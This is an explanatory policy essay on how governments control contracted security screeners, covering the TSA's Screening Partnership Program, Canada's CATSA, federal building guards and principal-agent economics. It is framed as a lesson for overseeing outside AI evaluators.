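# Government control over contracted screening staff, and what it implies for outside AI evaluators

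## Contracted screening and the difference between formal and substantive control

Governments often pay private companies to screen people, bags or goods for things the law forbids. The government answers to the public for the result, but the screeners work for the company. Airport security in the United States is a useful case because two workforces do the same job under one federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has been responsible for airport screening since 2001. At most airports the screeners are TSA employees. At about 20 airports they are contracted screeners, who are employed by a private company. Both groups follow the same written procedures.

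TSA has wide legal powers over contracted screeners, but how far those powers control what a screener does on a busy morning is a separate question. The same problem arises wherever a government relies on people it does not employ. It now also arises with outside AI evaluators, the people and organisations who test an AI developer's models or safeguards but are not on its staff, when they work for a government or under its rules. Airport screening has a longer record than outside AI evaluation.

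### From airline contractors to TSA contractors

Before 2001, private companies generally screened passengers and baggage, according to *Screening Partnership Program* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Airlines hired and paid these companies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, wrote the rules. The government's requirements therefore reached the checkpoint through two private parties, the airline and the screening company.

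At a July 2014 hearing, members of Congress were still arguing about what had been wrong with the pre-9/11 screening system (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Examining TSA's Management of the Screening Partnership Program*, 2015). Richard Hudson, the subcommittee chairman and a supporter of private screening, said that federal oversight and regulation had been "severely lacking before 9/11". Cedric Richmond, the senior minority member, blamed pay. He said companies had paid the bare minimum, so screeners left quickly and inexperienced people filled the lanes. Neither man gave figures, and each had a current policy to defend, so their statements are weak evidence of how the old system performed. Their disagreement is more useful for considering what supervision can achieve. Companies can do the work under proper government supervision if Hudson was right, but if Richmond was right, much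 also depends on who takes the job and how long they stay, which supervision does not settle.

Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act in November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September. The Act created TSA and made it responsible for securing every mode of transport. Federal employees took over screening at the great majority of commercial airports, but Congress also set up a pilot programme that let companies do the screening at a few. Under the pilot's terms in the U.S. Code (2011), TSA could choose no more than one airport from each of five security risk categories, and it had to provide federal supervisors to oversee all screening at each chosen airport. The categories run from X, which generally holds the airports with the most passengers, through I, II and III to IV, which holds the smallest airports.

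The pilot began on 19 November 2002 at five airports and ran for two years. Its aim, according to TSA's *Merging Private-sector Expertise and Public-sector Know How*, was to evaluate a private workforce under federal oversight. The contracted screeners had to meet every requirement that applied to federal ones. San Francisco International, the only category X airport in the group, has never had federal screeners. Under the older system, an airline had stood between the screening company there and the government, but the company now worked for the government directly.

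In 2004 TSA made the pilot permanent as the Screening Partnership Program (SPP) and opened it to any commercial airport. All five pilot airports stayed in. Growth since then has been slow, partly because of TSA's own policy. In January 2011 the head of the agency announced that he would not expand the programme unless he saw a "clear and substantial advantage" to it. Congress replaced that standard in 2012, and TSA must now approve an application if private screening would not compromise security or harm the cost-efficiency or effectiveness of screening. A 2018 law gave the agency 60 days to decide.

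GAO counted 16 participating airports in October 2012, ten of them in the two smallest categories. There were 18 by the 2014 hearing. A September 2025 copy of TSA's web page for applicants, *Screening Partnership Program*, lists 21. By July 2026 Jackson Hole in Wyoming was no longer on the list, and the remaining 20 ranged from San Francisco and Kansas City to a handful of small fields in Montana. *Why do some U.S. airports have private security, but others use TSA?* (Chappell, 2026) also put the number at about 20, and Federal News Network's *TSA to replace ‘Gold+’ in privatization push* (2026) gave the same count in August.

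### Who hires, pays, equips and directs the screeners

An airport that wants contracted screeners applies to TSA. If TSA approves, it runs the competition and signs the contract, and the winning company works for TSA. The airport may take part in evaluating the bids, but it gains no new role in the screening.

The company hires the screeners. Its candidates go through the same background check and must meet the same medical requirements as applicants for federal screening jobs. TSA pays the company, and the company pays its staff, so contracted screeners have kept receiving wages during government shutdowns while TSA's own officers worked without pay.

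Two provisions of the U.S. Code limit a screening company's profit. The company must give screeners pay and benefits no lower than federal screeners receive, and TSA is to contract at a price no higher than the government's own cost of screening that airport. If both provisions hold, a company can gain little on wages and cannot charge a premium, so much of its room for profit must come from how many people it employs and when they work. TSA lets the company decide how many screeners to employ, so staffing is one area where the company's interests could diverge from the government's, although companies must also meet the waiting-time standards in their contracts. The wage requirement may also be weaker than it appears. Hudson complained in 2014 that TSA calculated its own costs using the average screener's salary but let companies base their bids on the minimum salary.

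TSA appears to supply most of the screening equipment. The evidence is indirect. Afar's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* reports that Gold+, a plan TSA dropped in August 2026, would have given companies a much larger role in buying and maintaining checkpoint technology.

TSA also directs the work. It writes the standard operating procedures for each screening step, and GAO found that these leave little room for screening to vary between the two kinds of airport. The Federal Security Director (FSD), the TSA official responsible for security at an airport, gives the company operational direction but does not manage its workforce. At Punta Gorda in Florida, according to Airport Improvement's *How Privatized Screening is Reshaping Security at Select U.S. Airports* (2026), a TSA employee known as a technical monitor checks every day that screeners follow the procedures,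 and TSA holds a monthly performance call with the company. That description comes from an airport official who favours the programme, and TSA declined to take part in the article. Companies can suggest changes to recruiting, training and procedures, but TSA decides whether to adopt them and rewards the company when it does. Companies had submitted more than 200 ideas by 2012.

An airport that switches to a contractor may keep most of the same screeners. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior minority member and an opponent of the programme, told the 2014 hearing that the winning company recruits the TSA officers who already work at the airport. He meant this as a criticism, since he could not see how a new employer would make those officers better at the job. Keeping the same staff also makes the programme more informative, because where the same people work under the same procedures, the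 main things that change are the employer and the chain of command.

### Formal control, substantive control and four questions

Formal control is the legal or contractual right to set rules, give directions and impose penalties. Substantive control is the ability to determine how people do the work, find out when they do it wrong, and correct it. A government can gain formal control as soon as it signs a contract. Substantive control takes staff, time and information, and a government can lose it even if the contract doesn't change.

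A working test for the difference between formal and substantive control has four parts: whether the government knows what the staff do, and whether it can direct, correct, and replace them. The U.S. Code formally addresses each part for TSA but leaves something open in each.

The statute gives TSA substantial powers to learn what screeners at SPP airports are doing. TSA must provide federal supervisors to oversee all screening there, and it must run covert tests in which a tester poses as an ordinary passenger, so that staff do not know they are being tested. But a supervisor can spend the day on paperwork, or notice a shortcut and let it pass. Substantive control depends on whether TSA would hear about a skipped bag search from a source of its own, and how soon.

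TSA exercises its right to direct screeners through procedures, directives and orders, which the company must obey. This right amounts to substantive control if a change headquarters makes one day alters what screeners do the next, even on a shift that no official is watching. Correcting errors takes more than the remedial training that TSA must support for company staff. Someone must first trace the error to a person or a practice, and someone must check again after the training.

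TSA's bluntest power over a screening company is to replace it. TSA may suspend or end a contract if it finds that the company has "failed repeatedly" to comply with the rules on hiring, training or screening. It can also choose another company when a contract expires, and its web page lists 27 organisations eligible to bid. At San Francisco's airport, Covenant Aviation Security has screened passengers since 2002, but a Virginia firm, VMD, is due to take over on 1 December 2026 after what Covenant's president called TSA's normal competition process. SFGATE's *TSA Terminates Contractor at SFO After 24 Years* reports that Covenant filed layoff notices for 1,279 employees and that VMD is recruiting from among them. AviationPros' *SFO to Transition Security Screening Contract to VMD Corp* explains that the airport's retention policy requires the new company to keep existing staff for a 90-day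 trial period.

TSA can replace the company at San Francisco while most of the screeners stay in their jobs. This makes replacement easier, because the screening lanes stay open, but it also limits what replacement can fix. A new company may correct bad management, but bad habits among the screeners could persist unless the new managers notice them.

The answers to the four questions depend on one another, and most of all on what the agency knows. An agency that does not know what happens in the lanes cannot tell whether its directions had any effect, or whether a company deserves to lose its contract. The answers are also matters of degree and can differ from one part of the job to another. For example, TSA decides how a screener should search a bag, while the company decides how many screeners are on duty.

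Applying the test to the system before 2001 gives a fair idea of what the Act changed. The FAA could write rules, but it had no contract with the screening company that it could end. The most direct way to replace a poor company was through an airline, which also needed its flights to leave on time. Under the SPP, TSA has that direct power to replace a company. Legislation alone could not ensure that TSA would know more about the daily work than the FAA did.

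### A model of who really decides

In economics, a principal is the party that wants work done, and an agent is the party that does it and knows more about how it went. In this arrangement, TSA is the principal and the screening company is its agent. Within the company, the managers are principals and the screeners are their agents.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These correspond closely to formal and substantive control, although substantive control is a little broader because it includes finding and correcting mistakes afterwards. They explain how a principal can keep every right to decide and still leave most decisions to the agent. The principal can always overrule the agent, but a principal who knows little about the options risks choosing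 something worse, and so does better to approve the agent's proposal.

The model has several possible projects, which look identical at the start. Each would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects. Both sides investigate the projects. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Each side can raise its chance of learning by making more effort, but the extra effort is a burden. If the principal is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its favourite and the principal approves it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead, because at least one is bad enough to make a blind choice unwise.

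Suppose a busy agency has a 5 per cent chance of informing itself about a given matter (E = 0.05), while the contractor who handles it every day has a 90 per cent chance (e = 0.9). Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each of four cases.

| Who is informed | Formula | Probability | Whose preference prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ee | 0.045 | The principal's |
| Principal only | E(1 − e) | 0.005 | The principal's |
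| Agent only | (1 − E)e | 0.855 | The agent's |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.095 | No project goes ahead |

The agent's preference prevails with probability (1 − E)e, which is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The principal has the final word in every case but uses it effectively in 5 per cent of them. A modest increase in supervision has little effect. If E doubles to 0.10 and e stays at 0.9, the agent still prevails 81 per cent of the time. The principal would have to be informed half the time to reduce that to 45 per cent.

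How much this costs the principal depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and measure it with a number, α, between 0 and 1. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to it, the agent's favourite is worth αB on average. Before the cost of investigating, the principal can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

When α = 1, the agent's preferred option is as good for the principal as the principal's own, and the principal's expected benefit in the example is 0.905B. It falls short of B only because nobody knows enough to act 9.5 per cent of the time. The principal loses nothing by letting the agent make nearly all the choices. When α = 0.5, the expected benefit drops to about 0.48B, although the probabilities in the table are unchanged. The loss from the agent's real authority is (1 − E)e(1 − α)B, which is zero when α = 1. An agency whose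 contractor wants careful screening as much as it does can therefore manage with little substantive control. It needs more control over matters where the contractor would gain by doing something else, and the number of screeners on a shift may well be one of those matters.

Congruence also affects how much a sensible principal investigates. In the model, the benefit of a little more investigation is (1 − αe)B. When e is 0.9, the benefit is 0.1B if α is 1 and 0.55B if α is 0.5, so a principal that trusts its agent has good reason to supervise less. Aghion and Tirole treat α as given and known to the principal, but governments have to estimate it. A government that overestimates α will supervise too little, and may therefore take a long time to discover the error.

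Several other assumptions affect how well the model fits a checkpoint. Learning is all or nothing, and in the basic version the agent does not respond to money, though Aghion and Tirole relax this later. They also assume that nobody can describe the right project in a contract beforehand, whereas standard operating procedures set out the correct action in advance for much of screening. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from models of monitoring, in which both sides know from the start what counts as wrong and closer checking always improves behaviour. In their model, closer checking has a drawback, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule it puts less effort into finding good ideas. This concern applies somewhat to staffing plans or the ideas that companies send to TSA, but much less to checking whether a screener opened the bag.

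The case in which neither side is informed also needs adjusting, because in the model nothing happens, while at an airport the passenger still walks through and nobody knows whether the screening worked.

With those adjustments, the conditions that Aghion and Tirole associate with greater real authority for the agent are recognizable in screening. A principal with too many subordinates cannot learn much about any one of them, and a principal who must decide quickly makes only a cursory check. Time pressure is a considerable problem in screening, since a bag that has gone through is soon on an aircraft. Having several superiors may also help the agent if it can play them against each other, or restrain it if each can veto what it does. The pre-2001 companies had an airline and a regulator above them, and the model alone does not show which effect this had.

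However, an uninformed principal can sometimes use its formal authority to get some of the information it lacks. It rubber-stamps the agent's proposal under the assumption that even the agent's favourite project does the principal no harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole instead suppose that one of the projects the agent might favour would do real damage, and that the agent can prove what it knows. The principal can then withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the damaging project, though it still does not know which of the remaining projects is best.

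## What uniforms and government branding change

The uniform is the part of the arrangement that passengers can see. A government can put contracted screeners in its own uniform, leave them in the company's, or choose something in between. The choice could affect how readily passengers obey, how screeners think about their job, and whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. The evidence on these effects varies widely in quality, and any of them could occur without the government learning anything new about the work.

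### What contracted screeners wear

In the United States, at least some contracted screeners seem to wear uniforms close to TSA's. In *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026), aviation security researcher Sheldon Jacobson says the uniforms at San Francisco differ slightly from TSA's but "are similar enough that people will think, 'Oh, this is just the TSA.'" *TSA's New Controversial Security Program Just Launched* (Islands, 2026), a travel site's article, repeats another outlet's prediction that private screeners under the Gold+ plan would wear their company's uniform. Both could be true, since a company can design a uniform that resembles TSA's. Neither article cites a contract or a TSA statement on clothing, and TSA's 2008 answers to airports' questions cover staffing, benefits and liability but not uniforms. It is therefore unclear whether TSA requires the resemblance or the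 company chose it.

Canada has gone further by putting contracted screening officers in the uniform of the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA), a state-owned corporation that buys the uniforms itself. CATSA may screen people "either directly or through a screening contractor", according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Special Examination Report* (2025), and it uses contractors. CATSA's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 8,984 contracted screening officers and 507 employees of its own, or almost 18 contracted officers for each employee. CATSA's *Notice of Proposed Procurement* estimated that a contract to supply and manage uniforms would be worth C$105.7 million over up to five years and eight months, or about C$19 million a year. Some company branding remains, since GardaWorld, one of the contractors, has its own shoulder boards on the uniform.

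### How the public responds to a uniform

The best-known evidence that people obey uniforms comes from two street experiments. In the first, reported in Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), an experimenter stopped pedestrians and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger, or move away from a bus stop. The experimenter wore civilian clothes, a milkman's uniform or a guard's uniform. The sample was 153 adults, according to a revision guide, Save My Exams' *Situational Factors Research*. Each person saw one outfit and heard one request, so the nine combinations averaged only 17 people each.

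Pedestrians complied more with the guard than with the milkman or the civilian. The size of the difference is harder to establish, because secondary accounts conflict. Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*, a set of study notes, gives these compliance rates:

| Request | Civilian clothes | Milkman | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bag | 36% | 64% | 82% |
| Give a dime for a parking meter | 33% | 57% | 89% |
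| Move away from a bus stop | 20% | 21% | 56% |

*The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020), an article on the menswear blog Put This On, instead gives overall compliance rates of 19 per cent for the civilian, 14 per cent for the milkman and 38 per cent for the guard. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, since the guard's overall rate cannot be lower than the lowest of his three separate rates, 56 per cent. In both, the guard's overall compliance rate was at least double the civilian's. The accounts differ on the milkman, who did better than the civilian in one and worse in the other. This matters for a government choosing a uniform, because if a milkman's outfit helps, a company uniform with no official marks probably would too.

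In the second experiment, the guard again asked people to give a dime to a stranger. Whether he watched them afterwards made no difference to how many obeyed. Bickman concluded that people most likely obeyed because the guard seemed entitled to give orders. But college students who answered his questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the other two. Either people underestimate how uniforms affect them, or legitimacy is the wrong explanation.

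Two other field studies agree with Bickman's. In a 1988 experiment by Brad Bushman, summarised by the blog Behaviour Change (2014), a woman told passers-by to give change to someone parked at an expired meter. When she wore a uniform, 72 per cent complied, compared with 48 per cent when she dressed as a business executive and 52 per cent when she dressed as a panhandler. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, watched 726 drivers at four intersections in Lubbock, Texas, and found fewer illegal right turns on red when a uniformed figure stood at the corner. This is a little closer to a checkpoint, because the drivers were subject to a standing rule rather than asked for a favour.

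The experiments are hard to apply to airports because they compared an official-looking uniform with other clothes or with no authority figure at all, while an agency hiring contracted screeners chooses between two official-looking uniforms. Passengers also have a strong reason to cooperate whatever the screener is wearing, since they want to catch a flight. A government crest probably adds little to their obedience.

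Screeners at about 40 Canadian airports protested on 20 June 2022 by coming to work in street clothes. The protest soon became daily at many airports, according to United Steelworkers' *Airport screeners demand better working conditions* (2022). CTV News' *Security screeners stage 'Casual Monday' protest at Atlantic Canadian airports* reported that CATSA had assured Halifax's airport that the protest would not affect operations there. The assurance came from an interested party and did not measure the protest's effect, but it suggests that CATSA expected passengers to keep cooperating with screeners who were out of uniform.

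Even if uniforms and government branding had a large effect on passengers, that would not show whether screeners do the job properly. A passenger who puts a bag on the belt without arguing makes the search easier, but few passengers know the procedure well enough to notice a skipped step.

### Whether screeners identify with the badge

A uniform might also change how the person wearing it works. A screener who wears the state's crest may come to see screening as a public service and take more care over a search that nobody will check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would raise α, which measures how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's.

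In the earlier example, the agency could expect about 0.48B when α was 0.5. Doubling its chance of being informed would raise this to about 0.51B, while increasing α to 0.6 would raise it to about 0.56B. An agency therefore has good reason to want contracted staff to share its goals, but the example doesn't show whether a uniform can bring that about.

CATSA's president, Jacques Duchesneau, told uniform representatives that the uniform ensured people saw screening officers as security experts, according to its newsletter. When CATSA introduced an embroidered crest, it predicted that officers would wear the new items "with pride". CATSA chose the uniform, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the officers felt.

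The officers' own conduct is a little more informative, though ambiguous. Their 2022 protest was directed at the federal government, which the union's national director accused of disrespecting screeners for years (United Steelworkers, 2022). Their April 2024 protest was directed at GardaWorld, which had failed to pay wages on time. United Steelworkers' *Atlantic Canada's airport security screeners take job action* (2024) describes screeners at 15 airports wearing jeans, brighter colours and sneakers, and leaving off their GardaWorld shoulder boards. They kept coming to work throughout. They may have been rejecting the company while remaining loyal to the government, or they may have left off the boards only to make the protest visible, since they also stopped wearing their uniform trousers.

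Some unions want screeners to become public employees, though this may have more to do with pay and treatment than with loyalty to the government. A union witness told Canadian MPs that direct employment would make a huge difference to working conditions, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. In Daily Hive's *Docked pay and bureaucracy frustrations spark CATSA rallies at YVR*, another union, the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAMAW), called for screeners to work directly for the federal government and for the abolition of CATSA, whose uniform they wore.

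Protests cannot separate the effect of uniforms from the effects of pay and supervision. A better study would ask screeners which organisation they feel they belong to, in places where uniforms differ but pay and supervision are similar, and then compare their work.

### Who takes the blame, and who acts for the state

Branding affects whom people think they are dealing with. If Jacobson is right about San Francisco, many travellers there believe that TSA employs the screeners. When contractors' employees rallied outside Vancouver's airport, Global News called them "Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA) agents". The authority's own wording is inconsistent. Its recruitment page says that contracted security firms employ the screening officers, but CATSA's *Modern Slavery Act Report 2025-26* calls them "its Screening Officers".

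By contrast, TSA's arguments about legal responsibility do not depend on what screeners wear. TSA told airports in 2008 that searches by private screeners must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on unreasonable searches. It reasoned that the companies search at the federal government's instigation and under federal statutes and regulations. On that reading, a screener in a company shirt acts for the government as much as one in a TSA shirt. TSA also thought that airport operators who do no screening should not be liable for it, partly because they have no authority over the screeners, but it expected a court to make the final decision. Screening companies can apply for protection under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits after a terrorist attack.

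Canadian disputes have centred on the related question of how far CATSA may involve itself in the affairs of a workforce it does not employ. In 2009 five Garda screeners at Edmonton's airport refused to work because the company had not given them masks against swine flu. CATSA asked to join the case, arguing that it oversaw the screeners' work, set their procedures and had an active role in their health and safety. In *Decision*, the appeals officer, Guénette (2009), agreed to make CATSA a party because its interest was substantially the same as Garda's, but did not treat it as the screeners' employer.

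CATSA's authority over individual screeners came up again in Toronto. GardaWorld told a screener to attend an interview with CATSA about a security breach or face an indefinite unpaid suspension. His union argued that CATSA had no power to hold the interview, according to HRD's *When are union reps required at meetings?* In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the union could not raise that argument in its grievance against GardaWorld, so he did not decide how far CATSA's powers extend.

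The sharpest dispute was at Victoria's airport, where the contractor, Allied Universal, dismissed 27 screening officers and nine other employees in February 2024. CATSA had found "multiple instances of incomplete screening" at a checkpoint for people other than passengers. According to CTV News' *Victoria airport security screeners fired*, CATSA began reviewing the officers' certification and told Allied that it could not bill for their services, but denied ever asking for dismissals. The screeners' union, IAMAW, disputed this in *CATSA Interferes in Sub-Contractor Labour Relations* (2024). It called CATSA "the man behind the curtain" and said that Allied had meant to retrain the staff and bring them back to work until CATSA ordered their removal.

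On either account, Allied dismissed the women, and CATSA made it very expensive to keep them. In a speech recorded by openparliament.ca, an MP who took up the case said that CATSA had forced the employer to act, but also called one of the women "a loyal employee with CATSA for 16 years". The MP knew that she worked for a contractor and apparently described her this way because she had worn CATSA's uniform for so long.

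This confusion is the main objection to government branding. An SPP company sets its own staffing, so it may be at fault for a long queue. A traveller who takes the screeners for TSA officers will blame TSA, and the company's reputation will suffer less than it should. In Canada, where the uniform belongs to CATSA, passengers might also easily miss a change of contractor. For example, Allied held the contract at Victoria in early 2024, but CATSA's *Operating environment* now lists Paladin for the Pacific region.

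A company uniform could also mislead passengers, who might blame the company for procedures that the government wrote. If both names appear on the uniform, as they do on GardaWorld's shoulder boards, passengers can see that two organisations are involved, but not which one made a particular decision.

### What branding adds to control

Branding does little to help the government find out what screeners do, or direct, correct or replace them. At Victoria, CATSA's crest on the uniforms did not prevent or reveal the incomplete screening. CATSA learned of the problem from a complaint, investigated it, and acted through certification and billing. It could have done the same if the officers had worn Allied's uniforms.

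The better argument for branding is that it changes the government's own incentives. An agency that puts its name on a bag search or an AI evaluation will find it harder to dismiss bad work as the contractor's problem, so it may spend more on finding mistakes. CATSA's response at Victoria fits this explanation, since it was harsher than the company had apparently intended. But CATSA is legally responsible for screening, so it would have had reason to act whatever uniform the screeners wore.

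A scandal over the uniforms themselves is a somewhat better test, because the branding caused the embarrassment. SecurityInfoWatch's *Canadian Airport Security Uniforms Missing* (2004) reported that in December 2004 the Canadian broadcaster CBC obtained documents showing that 1,127 uniform parts had been lost or stolen in nine months, 226 of them with CATSA's logo. Bickman's results show why a missing badge is worrying. People obeyed his guard even though he was an experimenter in costume with no authority.

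CATSA tightened its rules after an outside review by Deloitte noted 4,600 branded items that the authority then had to account for. When a screener leaves, the contractor must now remove the person from a uniform database, collect the branded items, reissue or destroy them, and certify that it has done so. CATSA said it would fine contractors that failed to comply. It acknowledged that the public could see lost uniforms as a security risk, which supports the idea that having its name on them gave it a reason to act. But these controls cover only the clothing, and a contractor could follow all of them while its screeners searched bags badly.

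Having its name at stake can also tempt a government to play down a problem. Asked about the missing items, the transport minister stressed that they were only parts of uniforms, "ranging from belts to pants and shirts", and that nobody had reported any stolen, according to openparliament.ca (2004). He also gave the breakdown of the 226 items with the logo, which included 91 badges.

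## Training, certification and written procedures

Training and written procedures affect the work more directly than a uniform does, because they cover what a screener does with a bag. If TSA could write down everything good screening requires, and make sure every screener learned and did it, it would hardly matter who employed them. TSA has done much of this, and federal and contracted screeners differ much less in their rules than in their management.

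### From recruitment to the checkpoint

The company finds its own recruits. TSA's 2008 web page *Employment Opportunities with Our Private-Sector Screening Partners* linked to the companies' sites, though TSA disclaimed responsibility for their content. But TSA decides who is eligible. Candidates must meet every suitability requirement that applies to federal officers, including the background check and medical standard. The company chooses among the people who qualify, and TSA acknowledges that the local economy affects how easily the company can hire and keep them.

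Contracted screeners must also attend all the training that TSA provides, including courses at the TSA Academy, so a company cannot save money by shortening the training. Once certified, screeners recertify every year, and TSA can use the scores to compare contracted screeners with federal ones.

Since TSA also writes the procedures, the company mostly decides personnel matters, such as staff numbers and shift assignments. Some Federal Security Directors told GAO that they liked the programme because it reduced their involvement in human resources. Personnel decisions can affect screening even though they don't change the procedures. A well-trained screener may work less carefully at the end of a long shift, or when nobody is free to open suspicious bags.

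### What a procedure can settle

A written procedure works best when the screener can easily recognise the situation it covers and someone else can see how the screener responds. TSA does not publish its procedures, but a rule such as "if the metal detector sounds, search the passenger" would meet both conditions. Procedures can also specify the order of the steps, which items are prohibited and who may clear an alarm.

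Attention is harder to regulate. A procedure can require screeners to watch the X-ray screen and limit how long they do so without a break. But a daydreaming screener can look much like one who is concentrating, so a supervisor may not know whether the procedure is working.

A rule to open every suspicious bag depends on a screener's judgement of what is suspicious, and two screeners with the same manual may disagree about a dark shape behind a laptop in an unclear image. TSA could remove that judgement by requiring a search of every bag with a dark shape in it, but the queue would grow and screeners would spend much of their time on harmless bags. Training screeners with many example images probably helps more than adding detail to the manual.

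A screener must also be willing to slow the queue. Everyone in line notices the delay when a screener opens a bag, but they see a benefit only if it contains something dangerous. The procedure may require screeners to resolve every doubt, but screeners still set their own threshold for doubt. The company influences that threshold through staffing, because a search holds up the lane longer when few people are on duty.

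Written duties can also conflict. *Homeland Security* (Goldstein 2009), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of GAO, gives an example from the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which hires private companies to guard federal buildings. GAO asked more than 50 guards whether they would help an FPS inspector chase someone escaping from a building in handcuffs, as had happened in 2008. Some said they would. Others said they would probably stay at their posts because they feared being fired for leaving, and some worried about a lawsuit over the use of force. FPS policy made guards responsible for detaining lawbreakers, but the guards were unsure how to reconcile this with their duty to stay at their posts. Goldstein suggested more scenario-based training.

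### Cost-cutting and the quality a contract leaves out

If a government could fully specify good screening in a contract, it would get the same result from a contractor as from its own employees. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from this point and examines what changes when the contract is incomplete.

In their model, one manager runs a service, such as a prison, and can put effort into two kinds of change. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort *i* goes into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after the expense of the improvement itself. The contract covers neither change, because nobody can foresee every way to save money or do the job better. Society's net gain from the manager's efforts is

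c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

Contracting changes who may decide the matters that the contract leaves out. A contractor can cut a cost without asking permission. It keeps the whole saving, and the government bears the loss of quality. But nobody will pay the contractor for an improvement unless the government agrees to, and the model assumes that the two sides bargain and split the gain equally. The contractor therefore chooses e and i to maximise

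c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, and so has to take the loss of quality into account. The manager also receives a smaller share of the gains, because the government could carry out some of the ideas with a different manager. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gains that depends on keeping this one. The public manager maximises

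(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

The contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. The public manager does too little of both.

Suppose c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 20√i and λ = 0.5, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The contractor cuts costs until another dollar of effort saves only one dollar, which happens when 10/√e = 1, so e is 100 and the saving is 200. Because the contractor receives only half the value of an improvement, it stops improving quality when 5/√i = 1, so i is 25 and the improvement is worth 100. The public manager's choice of e depends on how much cost-cutting damages quality. If each dollar saved destroys 20 cents of quality, the manager stops when 0.25 × 0.8 × 10/√e = 1, so e is only 4. The table compares this case with one in which each dollar saved destroys 80 cents of quality.

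| Quality lost per dollar saved | Who provides the service | Saving | Quality lost | Quality gained | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | Contractor | 200 | 40 | 100 | 125 | 135 |
| 20 cents | Public manager | 40 | 8 | 50 | 10.25 | 71.75 |
| 80 cents | Contractor | 200 | 160 | 100 | 125 | 15 |
| 80 cents | Public manager | 10 | 8 | 50 | 6.5 | 45.5 |

The contractor behaves the same way in both cases because it doesn't consider the damage. With these numbers, contracting is better as long as each dollar saved destroys less than about 63 cents' worth of quality.

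In the model, contracting is better when cost-cutting does little harm to quality, or when there is little scope to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives to improve the service. In-house provision is better when cost-cutting does serious harm and contractors have no great advantage in improving quality. Competition can strengthen the case for contracting if users can judge quality and switch providers. Air passengers can judge the length of a queue but not the chance that a screener would miss a bomb, so competition would do little to improve detection.

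Hart and colleagues assume that cost-cutting never destroys more value than it saves. They note that this excludes some realistic cases, such as a contractor failing to train prison guards. Screening may well be another exception, since the money saved on a few hours of training is tiny compared with the damage from a successful attack.

TSA rules out several of the savings available to the contractor in the model. A screening company cannot pay less than the federal rate, skip the Academy or drop a step from the procedures. The model predicts that contractors will always be cheaper, but according to GAO, TSA estimated that airports in the SPP would cost 3 per cent more to run in 2011 than airports with federal screeners. TSA was not a neutral judge, and GAO had found that an earlier estimate overstated the relative cost of contractors. Still, the figure is consistent with companies having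 little left to cut. Staffing is the main exception, and the model's warning still applies there.

### Effort moves to what the government measures

Hart and colleagues relate their work to that of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that a strong incentive to pursue one objective can lead an agent to neglect others. This happens because spending more time and effort on one task makes it harder to do the others well.

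Careful attention is harder to measure at a checkpoint than waiting time. A company that could lose money over long queues will press its screeners to work faster, and they may do so by spending less time on each image, perhaps without breaking any written rule. TSA could weaken the incentive for speed, or measure missed items as well and give them enough weight to matter.

An airport's federal managers may also be under pressure to shorten queues, so this argument alone is not a reason to prefer federal employees. Contracting makes the problem worse only if the contract rewards speed more strongly than TSA rewards it among its own staff. If TSA could measure both speed and detection well, strong incentives would be much safer, and it would be an advantage that contractors respond more to money.

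### Guards at federal buildings

FPS, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), spent almost $1.7 billion, about 76 per cent of its budget, on more than 13,000 contract guards in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025). The guards check visitors' identification and screen their bags at about 2,500 buildings.

Unlike TSA, FPS leaves most of the training to the companies. In 2009 a new guard needed about 128 hours of training. The company provided 112 hours, mostly basic instruction and firearms practice. FPS provided an eight-hour introductory course and eight hours on X-ray machines and walk-through metal detectors. The training on screening equipment, which FPS taught itself, therefore made up only a sixteenth of the total.

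FPS did not always provide the required X-ray and magnetometer training. In one region, about 1,500 guards had received none since 2004, because FPS had nobody there with both the qualifications and the time to teach it. They still worked at building entrances, and one company relied on its veteran guards to show newcomers how to use the machines. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010) reports that FPS responded to Goldstein's testimony by doubling the requirement to 16 hours, but that the guards in this region had still not been trained by January 2010. In 2013, 133 of about 350 guards at one company had never had screener training, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2013).

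The companies also had failings. GAO checked the records of 663 guards at seven companies and found that 411 (62 per cent) had at least one expired certification, such as a firearms qualification, background investigation or first-aid certificate. By February 2010, 435 of the 663 were fully certified, 167 were not, and 61 had left the contract. In 2013 GAO examined 276 files from 11 companies and found that 64 lacked at least one required document. Neither sample represents all FPS guards. The 62 per cent figure also measures compliance better than skill, since a guard with an expired first-aid certificate may still be able to read an X-ray image.

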